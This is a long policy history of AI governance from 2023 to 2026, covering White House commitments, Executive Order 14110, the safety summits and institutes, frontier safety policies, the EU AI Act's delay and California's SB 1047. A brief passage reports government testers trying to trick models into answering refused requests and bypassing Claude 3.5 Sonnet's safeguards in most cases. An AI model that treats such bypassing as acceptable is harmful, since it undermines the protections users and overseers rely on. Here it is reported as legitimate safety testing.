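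Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May and proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. IBM's witness opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, much as AI100's experts had in 2016. Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing it was much easier than signing the pause letter because signatories didn't have to do anything.

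### Promises to the White House

The White House called in the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in early May. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, made voluntary commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, share what they learned about risks, and guard their unreleased model weights (the learned settings that make up a model). They would also reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what each major model could and could not do. The last two promises, to study social risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer, were too general to verify.

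Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies therefore promised very little about products already on sale, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have avoided most of the duties. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the wording in their version to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

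President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), but the government set up no way to monitor them. The Federal Trade Commission can in principle punish a company for a deceptive public promise, but it would have struggled to prove a breach because the wording was so loose. The commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and they were still in place after the administration that negotiated them left office.

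*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

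A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Except for the public reports, the companies had not promised to disclose what they did, and they had good reasons not to describe their defences against theft. Some signers, such as Nvidia and Palantir, mostly did not build the kind of model the promises covered. High scores are just as hard to interpret, because they may reflect what a company was already doing. OpenAI, for example, had used outside testers and published a system card for GPT-4 before it made any promise.

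### The executive order and its threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. It gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, on subjects from workers' rights to housing discrimination, but put few duties on companies. Its most important duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry and lets courts punish those who wilfully withhold it. The free-market Mercatus Center criticised the use of a Cold War defence law for this purpose.

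The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies developing a model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health to tell the government how they planned to train it, how they protected its weights, and how it performed in safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a better definition, this applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of any computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report it.

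A cluster at the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to train a model at the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. In practice clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so about a month is more realistic. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the model threshold, so the order probably covered no model then on the market.

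Computing power is a crude measure of danger, since better methods can produce the same abilities with fewer operations. Its advantage is that a developer knows the figure before training starts, when the model cannot yet be tested. The order gave the government information it could not have obtained from promises. But it did not set a safety standard, and a company that reported a dangerous result could still release the model.

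Biden still framed AI as a race. The order's opening says that the speed of progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment", and CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) described the order's goal as protecting Americans and keeping their competitive advantage. His successor revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

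### Bletchley and the first safety institutes

The British summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. China and the United States both signed. The countries agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and to develop policies for dealing with them, but each could choose its own. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that by focusing on one problem and including the companies, the summits may have saved years compared with the usual way of building international institutions.

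In the second day's agreement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI supported testing models for national security risks before and after release. China was not part of it. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do the testing, and the United States announced its own the same week.

The institutes employ technical staff to look for dangerous abilities. They ask a model expert questions about chemistry and biology, set it hacking tasks, and try to trick it into answering requests it should refuse. They can also compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. The developer gets the results and decides what to do about them. The British institute could test only what companies let it see. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the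 four big developers had not yet given the institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley.

Access improved later that year. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August 2024, and the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it. The American team bypassed the model's safeguards in most cases. Neither institute could have stopped the release, though by Anthropic's own assessment the model wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

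### How a frontier safety policy works

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, based on an idea from METR, the group that later tested o3. Such a policy only requires people to agree on what should happen if a particular test comes out badly, even if they disagree about whether AI is dangerous in general. OpenAI published its version in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit.

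Anthropic's policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under the October 2024 version, a model needs the third level of protection against misuse and theft if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tests for this ability before release, and if it can't rule it out, it must treat the model as having it.

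This happened in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic was not sure the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule this out. It released the model with the stronger protection, including programs that check questions and answers for help with such weapons, and limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the model weights.

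The policy worked roughly as intended in this case, and the added safeguards cost money and sometimes block harmless questions. But Anthropic itself had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results. About a week before the release, it had also narrowed its standard on theft so that it no longer covered the most sophisticated insiders. The original policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put the right safeguards in place, but in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause alone.

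### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 spread this idea to companies that had no such policy. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the agreement in a policy database, each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and publish all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. "In the extreme", the companies would not develop or deploy a model at all. They also had to explain publicly any later changes to their approach.

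Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the agreement, as did the Chinese company Zhipu. In principle this dealt with the problem in the pause letter, because companies would stop only when a model was dangerous, and their main rivals had promised the same. But each company would choose its own thresholds, so two rivals could keep the promise while applying very different standards. Bengio welcomed the agreement but told Tech Monitor that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

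Twenty-seven nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Interest was already fading a little by then. *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit*, by IFOW, a British institute that studies work, reports that companies sent lawyers to Seoul after sending chief executives to Bletchley.

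### Why it happened in 2023

ChatGPT and GPT-4 let politicians see for themselves abilities that experts had earlier told them were decades away. Everything else surely depended on this, and it also led European legislators to add rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act. But the models' release does not fully explain the timing. GPT-4 was already out when Britain published its plan, which proposed no new laws, although officials had presumably written most of it earlier. Over the next ten weeks, the week-old pause letter gained most of its signatures, Hinton left Google, the statement on extinction came out, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The British case suggests that warnings from famous researchers and executives mattered at least as much as the models did.

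Public opinion supported the change but probably did not start it. A YouGov poll in April 2023 found that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause, and in May 61% told Reuters and Ipsos that AI threatened the future of humanity. The Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022. Yet 82% of Americans had told Oxford researchers in 2018 that AI or robots needed careful management, and no major federal law followed. Pew's figure was almost unchanged, at 51%, in August 2024, when political interest in AI safety was past its peak. Very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, so politicians risked little by doing nothing.

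Companies also had their own reasons to want rules. In October 2023 Andrew Ng accused large companies of spreading fear of extinction to win regulation that would burden competitors that give their models away. Altman's licensing plan could have had that effect, although he asked Congress to spare small companies and open-source projects. Ng's accusation doesn't fit Hinton and Bengio well, since Hinton gave up his job and neither had a frontier company to protect.

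Competition would also lead a careful company to ask for rules that bind its rivals. An established company that wanted to keep others out might ask for the same rules, so the testimony of 2023 doesn't show which motive a company had. The companies' interests are easier to see in the terms of their promises. These applied mostly to future models, and the first companies to sign scored best on Wang and colleagues' test, perhaps because they were already doing much of what they promised.

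### Extinction and present harms

Timnit Gebru and her co-authors objected to the pause letter within days. The letter's first footnote cites their paper on large language models, which led to Gebru's departure from Google, but they said the letter misused it. They argued that talk of future minds distracted from how companies were already exploiting badly paid workers, taking people's data, filling the internet with false material and gathering power. An editorial in *Nature* made a similar argument in June 2023. It also suits a company if politicians worry about a model it has not built yet rather than one already being used to reject job applicants.

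The documents of 2023 only partly support this. The White House commitments cover bias, privacy and the protection of children, and Biden's order has long passages on discrimination and workers. Some measures help with both kinds of harm, since a company that has to let outsiders test its models can hardly limit the tests to one danger. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. Reading headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophes but not less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

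These experiments measured public opinion, but the critics worried mainly about how governments spend limited time. The Seoul summit supports that concern, because the frameworks companies promised there cover only severe risks, and civil society groups hardly took part.

### How deep the change went

No frontier company paused. On 10 May 2023, seven weeks after the date on the pause letter, Google said it was already training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. According to Stanford HAI, private investment in generative AI worldwide grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25 billion, and American private investment in all AI rose from $67 billion that year to $109 billion in 2024. Congress held hearings and private forums but passed no law on frontier models. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators published a plan for AI. Its clearest number was a goal of at least $32 billion a year for AI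 research, which came from the commission Schmidt had chaired.

Just after the February deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies, found that most of the 16 original signers of the Seoul promises, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fulfilled every part. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that by November 2025 there were 20 signers, and eight of them, including all three Chinese signers, had published no framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists Mistral and Inflection as having no framework, and notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

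The leading American companies did publish, so the failures were mostly at companies further from the frontier. Those failures still matter because Mistral and Zhipu release models that anyone can download, and a company can't withdraw such a model if it turns out to be dangerous.

Most of the safety frameworks that companies published were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have promised a lot more without inventing anything. All 12 scored below 25% on specifying how much risk the company would accept, and many used phrases such as "may consider"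 for decisions as important as a pause.

This is a demanding standard for a young field, and one of the researchers who did the scoring had also led the work on the benchmark. The scores measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. But vague wording is itself a problem, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to "consider" something. Some promises also became weaker. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications.

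Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. Like OpenAI's clause on rivals, this could let standards fall across companies even if each one keeps its commitments.

The policies have had more effect as a model for legislation. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it. Companies can also use a framework to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that promised in Seoul to write down its own limits could therefore be legally bound by them, which gives it a reason to keep them vague.

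## The European Union's AI Act under competitive pressure, 2018–2026

The European Union (EU) is the best test of whether a major power could put rules first, because in 2024 it became the first to pass a general law on AI. The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets conditions for others, and requires companies to test the most powerful models. But in 2026 the EU postponed most of the conditions days before they were due to apply, partly because its leaders feared falling further behind the United States and China.

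### Trust as a way to compete

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, already feared that Europe would fall behind when it published the EU's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, in 2018. It estimated that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and warned that European industry "cannot miss the train". It wanted to raise public and private investment from about €4–5 billion in 2017 to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020.

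But the Commission also described Europe's values as a "competitive edge". It reasoned that people adopt technology more readily if they trust it, so good rules would increase demand. The lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2018) replied the same day that the EU could undermine its own chances with new rules on copyright, privacy, consumers and online platforms.

The Commission began with guidelines. Its expert group received more than 500 comments on a draft and presented the final version, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April 2019. Over 350 organisations then tested a checklist based on the group's seven requirements. According to the Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they reported that existing law already covered several of the requirements, but in many industries did not specifically cover transparency, human oversight or the ability to trace a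 system's decisions. Consulting and testing in this way was a sensible way to find out what a new law should contain, though it took time.

The White Paper also gave a commercial reason for acting. Germany's advisers had proposed a system with five levels of risk, Denmark was trying out a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certificate. If every country set its own rules, a start-up would face different ones at each border. A single European law could be easier for companies to follow, even if it was stricter than what some countries would have chosen.

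The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament's summary of the proposal (2021) mentions the growing number of countries investing heavily in AI and the EU's interest in leading the world in human-centred AI. This economic language is weak evidence of what officials cared about most, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties allow. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power over trade between member countries, so the first article of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) begins with improving the internal market.

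### How the Act classifies a system

The Act has four levels of risk:

| Risk | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| High | Hiring, exams, loans, medical devices | Manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
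| Minimal | Spam filters, most video games | None |

A program that matches jobseekers with vacancies, for example, isn't one of the banned uses. Under the Commission's guide to classification, the next step is to check whether the program is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift or a toy. It isn't. The step after that is to check whether its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. It does, because the list includes recruitment.

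The developer could still try to claim an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow clerical task. The Commission's worked examples rule this out for a matching program, since its recommendations affect which candidates employers see. Having a person make the final decision wouldn't exempt the program either, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so that oversight can't also be grounds for an exemption. A program that only copied details from CVs into a standard form would probably be exempt.

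The matching program is therefore high-risk. Its developer may sell it only if it meets the conditions, which the developer can certify itself for most uses in Annex III. The duties generally don't apply to a system that was on the market before they took effect, unless the developer later changes its design significantly. If the rules are delayed, some systems released in the meantime can therefore remain exempt long after the delay ends.

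### Models without a purpose

This method depends on knowing what a system is for, which is difficult when the same model can write both poems and job rejections. The 2021 proposal said almost nothing about such models. Neuillé (2025), in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation*, uses China's deepfake rules as an example of how quickly AI law becomes outdated, because the regulator issued them five days before ChatGPT came out and had to write new ones within months. The EU's draft was just as outdated, but legislators were still negotiating and could add to it.

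The AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model some basic duties, such as documenting the model, respecting copyright and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. Under Article 51, the law presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add other models to the category. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's answers on general-purpose models estimate that training such a model costs tens of millions of euros, and note that only a handful of companies do so.

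The EU's threshold for training compute is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order, low enough to cover GPT-4. The Act is also stronger than the order because the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and, if necessary, require it to withdraw a model from the European market.

### France and Germany defend their start-ups

Companies had raised objections while the Act was being drafted. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* magazine obtained. In May 2023, about a week after asking the US Senate to license powerful models, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the remark within days. In June the Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models).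 More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, then signed a letter warning that the Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, helped organise the letter. By then he advised and owned shares in Mistral, a Paris start-up that former DeepMind and Meta researchers had founded that spring. Germany also had a national contender, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, which announced over $500 million in funding in early November.

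Days later, France, Germany and Italy told the other member countries that they opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers publish a description of each model and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

This argument has some merit, since a developer can't foresee every use of its model, and paperwork that Google would hardly notice could occupy a good part of a start-up's staff. But a hospital that builds a service on somebody else's model can't inspect how the developer trained it. If the developer had no duties, much of the work of making the service safe would fall on the hospital, and in Europe far more companies use such models than build them.

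Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. It imposed basic duties on the developers of all general-purpose models, with exemptions for many open models, and heavier duties only on the developers of models above the threshold. At the time, those models were probably GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, so Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not yet face the heavier duties. President Macron still complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France agreed to the text in February 2024, and later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested €15 million. The deal annoyed members of the Parliament who had heard many appeals to European independence. Aleph Alpha largely stopped competing to build the most capable models that year.

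Competition clearly affected these negotiations, since two governments tried to spare companies they hoped would catch up with their American rivals. But the duties would also have applied to OpenAI and Google in Europe, so fear of losing to less careful rivals only partly explains the objection. Lobbying and the cost of complying, which weighs more on small companies, explain the rest.

### From Draghi to the omnibus

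The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Less than six weeks later, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks, and said that such rules held back young companies. Most of his report was about other things, especially the extra €750–800 billion a year he thought Europe needed to invest. But governments acted first on deregulation, which costs them much less than investment.

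In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for an AI liability directive, on the same day that the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised European rules in Paris. The Commission said that member countries were unlikely to agree on the proposal. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a system had caused the harm, which the White Paper had described as hard for victims to prove. A revised product liability law, which applies from 9 December 2026, covers software and therefore some of the same harms. It helps people injured by a faulty system, but not people unfairly rejected for a job by one.

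The rules for general-purpose models went ahead, applying from 2 August 2025. That July the Commission published a code of practice and, on 18 July, guidelines on which models the rules cover (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the rules. Under Article 55, developers of systemic-risk models who do not sign the code must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers did not sign either.

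Also in July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause before the main duties took effect. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. In September Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules, and on 19 November the Commission proposed one in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Euronews (2025) listed software for analysing CVs, marking exams and assessing loans among the systems that would get more time.

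The Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its announcement *AI Act* (2026). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have applied, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) shows. Together with the dates in the Council of the EU's announcement of the final vote, this leaves the Act as follows:

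| Part of the Act | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans such as the one on social scoring | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and loans | August 2026 | Delayed to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | Delayed to August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | August 2027 | Moved to the EU's separate machinery rules |
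| National test schemes for new AI ("sandboxes") | August 2026 | Delayed to August 2027 |
| Ban on AI for making sexual images of real people without consent, or of child abuse | None | Added, from December 2026 |

### Why the EU delayed its own rules

Officials gave two reasons. One was that companies did not yet have the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, a problem that Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* emphasises. A duty to use suitable data, for instance, is hard to follow until someone defines "suitable" for a hiring program. The Commission was also late with its guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which were due by 2 February 2026 and came out in May, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). If governments lacked the staff or knowledge to regulate AI, they would probably miss deadlines like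 these.

The other reason was competition. The Council, which represents the member countries, called the omnibus "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union" and traced it to Draghi's report. Missing standards can justify a delay, but they don't explain why the EU also moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach. Both reasons were probably real, and the missing standards made it much easier to act on concerns about competitiveness.

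The delayed duties fall on Europe's banks, hospitals and manufacturers. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that the banks were pleased. The rules for the most powerful models, which fall mostly on American companies, stayed almost unchanged. France and Germany had fought hard over these rules in 2023, when each had a start-up that it hoped would soon build such models. This pattern is compatible with the EU regulating most willingly where it has least to lose, but it doesn't prove that the EU spares its own companies on purpose. The delay could also have a practical cause, since the standards for the delayed duties were not ready, while the code of practice for the most powerful models was.

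The EU also added a ban after a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The EU could therefore still add new rules within months when there was clear evidence of harm, even in a law meant to help companies compete.

The omnibus has critics on both sides. Many civil society groups opposed it because it leaves people without protection for longer. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has postponed these demands without fixing them. If she is right, companies will ask for another delay in 2027.

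### Did regulation cost Europe its place?

Stanford HAI counted three notable AI models from Europe in 2024, against 40 from the United States and 15 from China. Critics of EU regulation blame the rules for much of this gap, and the best evidence for their view comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In 2022 the economist Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones. Draghi cited research finding that the law had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. Privacy law has also delayed foreign products. Google opened Bard to Europeans in July 2023, almost four months after Americans could use it, and Meta's AI assistant arrived well over a year late.

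The cost of complying with the AI Act is harder to judge because most of its duties don't apply yet. Song (2026), in the South Korean outlet Wikitree, reports an estimate of about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a range of €23,850 to €40,400 per system to the Commission. The €29,300 matches a 2021 study for the Commission, which assumed a system that cost €170,000 to develop, so complying would add about 17%. A company without a quality management system would also have to set one up for an estimated €193,000 to €330,000, which is a small expense for a large bank but could be a start-up's whole budget for a year.

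The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the 2021 study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the study objected that this estimate applied the costs to all AI systems, when only around a tenth would be high-risk. Many of the affected companies, such as makers of medical devices, already do much of the required work to comply with other laws.

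The main reason to doubt that regulation caused Europe's lag in AI investment is that the lag came before the rules. In 2016 North American investors were already putting about five times as much into AI as European ones. The GDPR did not apply until 2018, and the Commission did not propose the AI Act until 2021. The expectation of strict rules may have put some investors off earlier, but it is unlikely to have done so by 2016.

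Other differences are larger than the compliance costs. Draghi reported that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%. He also found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, which matters a lot for data centres. Europe designs none of the leading AI chips, although a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture them. Federal Reserve economists estimated in a 2025 note that the EU has about 5% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity.

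The European market is also less unified than it looks. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that the remaining barriers between EU countries were equivalent to tariffs of 44% on goods and 110% on services. The method behind these figures is disputable, but a French start-up that wants German customers does have to deal with another language, tax system and company law. Some of this is a regulatory problem, but it comes from having 27 sets of rules, which the Commission gave as a reason for a single AI law.

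Britain is a rough comparison because it left the EU and passed no general AI law. It still attracted only $4.5 billion of private AI investment in 2024, about a twenty-fourth of the American total. Britain kept a version of the GDPR, so the comparison is better evidence about the AI Act than about regulation in general. On this evidence, Europe probably lost some start-ups and got some products later because of its rules, but the rules explain only a small part of its lag in frontier models, since Mistral would still lack OpenAI's money and chips if the AI Act were abolished.

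### Seven gigafactories

The EU has begun to spend more on these other problems. When its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI, in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion. She also said that technological sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers, would cost at least €500 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, 2026). At the end of November, the EU's envoy for industrial AI proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026).

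The seven gigafactories would cost a little over €4 billion each on average, and far less in total than the $500 billion planned for Stargate in the United States. They would presumably run on American chips, at least at first, so they would make Europe less dependent on American cloud companies but not on Nvidia. They could still be useful to researchers, and to companies that want to adapt models to their own needs.

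### Whether the rules spread

The EU hoped that other countries would copy the Act, and the Commission's *AI Act* page still describes it as a law that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally". The theory behind such hopes goes back to the economist Charles Tiebout, who in 1956 described towns that compete for residents through their local policies, so that people choose a town much as they choose a product. Smuha applied this idea to countries and AI but doubted that AI met the conditions for such competition to produce good rules.

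Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, adds that companies take part in this competition by trying to influence the rules or moving to where the rules are weakest. Governments can reduce this by agreeing on common rules, but their interests differ so much that Lancieri expects agreement mainly among small groups of similar countries.

So far, fewer countries have followed the Act than followed the GDPR. South Korea passed a general AI law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" systems, and Vietnam passed a law based on levels of risk a year later. Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill. But Canada's bill lapsed, Japan chose a law that mainly promotes AI, and Britain never introduced a general AI law. The first-mover advantage that Smuha described depends on other countries following, so the EU had less reason to move first when fewer did.

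A law can also have effects abroad without other governments copying it, if companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. This is more likely for general-purpose models than for hiring software. A company trains one model for the whole world, so the results of a test it runs for the EU also apply to the model it sells in Texas. A company that makes hiring software can sell one version in Germany and another everywhere else. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* suggests that the United States could benefit with little effort by requiring companies to send American authorities any incident report they file in the EU.

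Smuha also argues that if every country copied the EU's rules and they turned out to be bad, the mistake would be worldwide, and nobody could point to a better alternative. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties are now due to apply. Its fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year. Still, European officials may first learn how such duties work in practice from South Korea, which they had expected to follow the EU.

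## The dispute over AI rules in the United States, 2024–2026

While the EU was finishing its AI Act, American legislators were arguing about whether frontier models needed binding rules. California acted first, because Congress had passed nothing and most of the frontier companies were based there. The federal government then spent much of 2025 trying to stop state AI laws. By late 2026, members of both parties in Congress were proposing rules in some ways stricter than the ones California had rejected, though President Trump saw little need for them.

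### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. The 10^26 figure matched the reporting threshold in President Biden's executive order.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026 it would also have needed a yearly outside audit. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would have had to submit their plans to the state's attorney general, who could hold them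 liable if a model they controlled caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Many of these companies had made similar but legally unenforceable promises in Seoul that May.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Anthropic gave its support only after Wiener dropped a planned regulatory division and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 employees of frontier companies also supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who created ImageNet, feared it would discourage companies from giving their models away. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress opposed it too.

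OpenAI wrote to Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set rules on national security. Other opponents warned outright that the bill would help China. Wiener answered that a company could not avoid the bill's requirements by moving, because they applied to anyone doing business in the state.

A company that fears only its competitors should accept a rule that binds them equally, as the California bill did. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway, which suggests that they worried more about liability and cost than about losing ground to one another. The argument about China is harder to dismiss, because a Chinese company could avoid the bill's requirements by putting a model online for anyone to download without doing business in California.

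Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the state assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9 on 28 August and that the Chamber of Commerce urged a veto. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. He argued that a large model doing trivial work would face strict standards, while a small specialised one could be just as dangerous and escape them, which might give the public "a false sense of security". He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies but did not mention China.

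DeepSeek's V3 model, released that December, gave Newsom's objection some support. It took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations to train, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, and performed about as well as leading American models from earlier in the year. But if small models can be dangerous, that is a reason to cover them as well as the large ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, thought the bill mostly required a company to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied in a statement from his office that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

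A year later Newsom signed a law with the same threshold for computing power but without SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Those provisions therefore probably did more to defeat SB 1047 than its threshold did.
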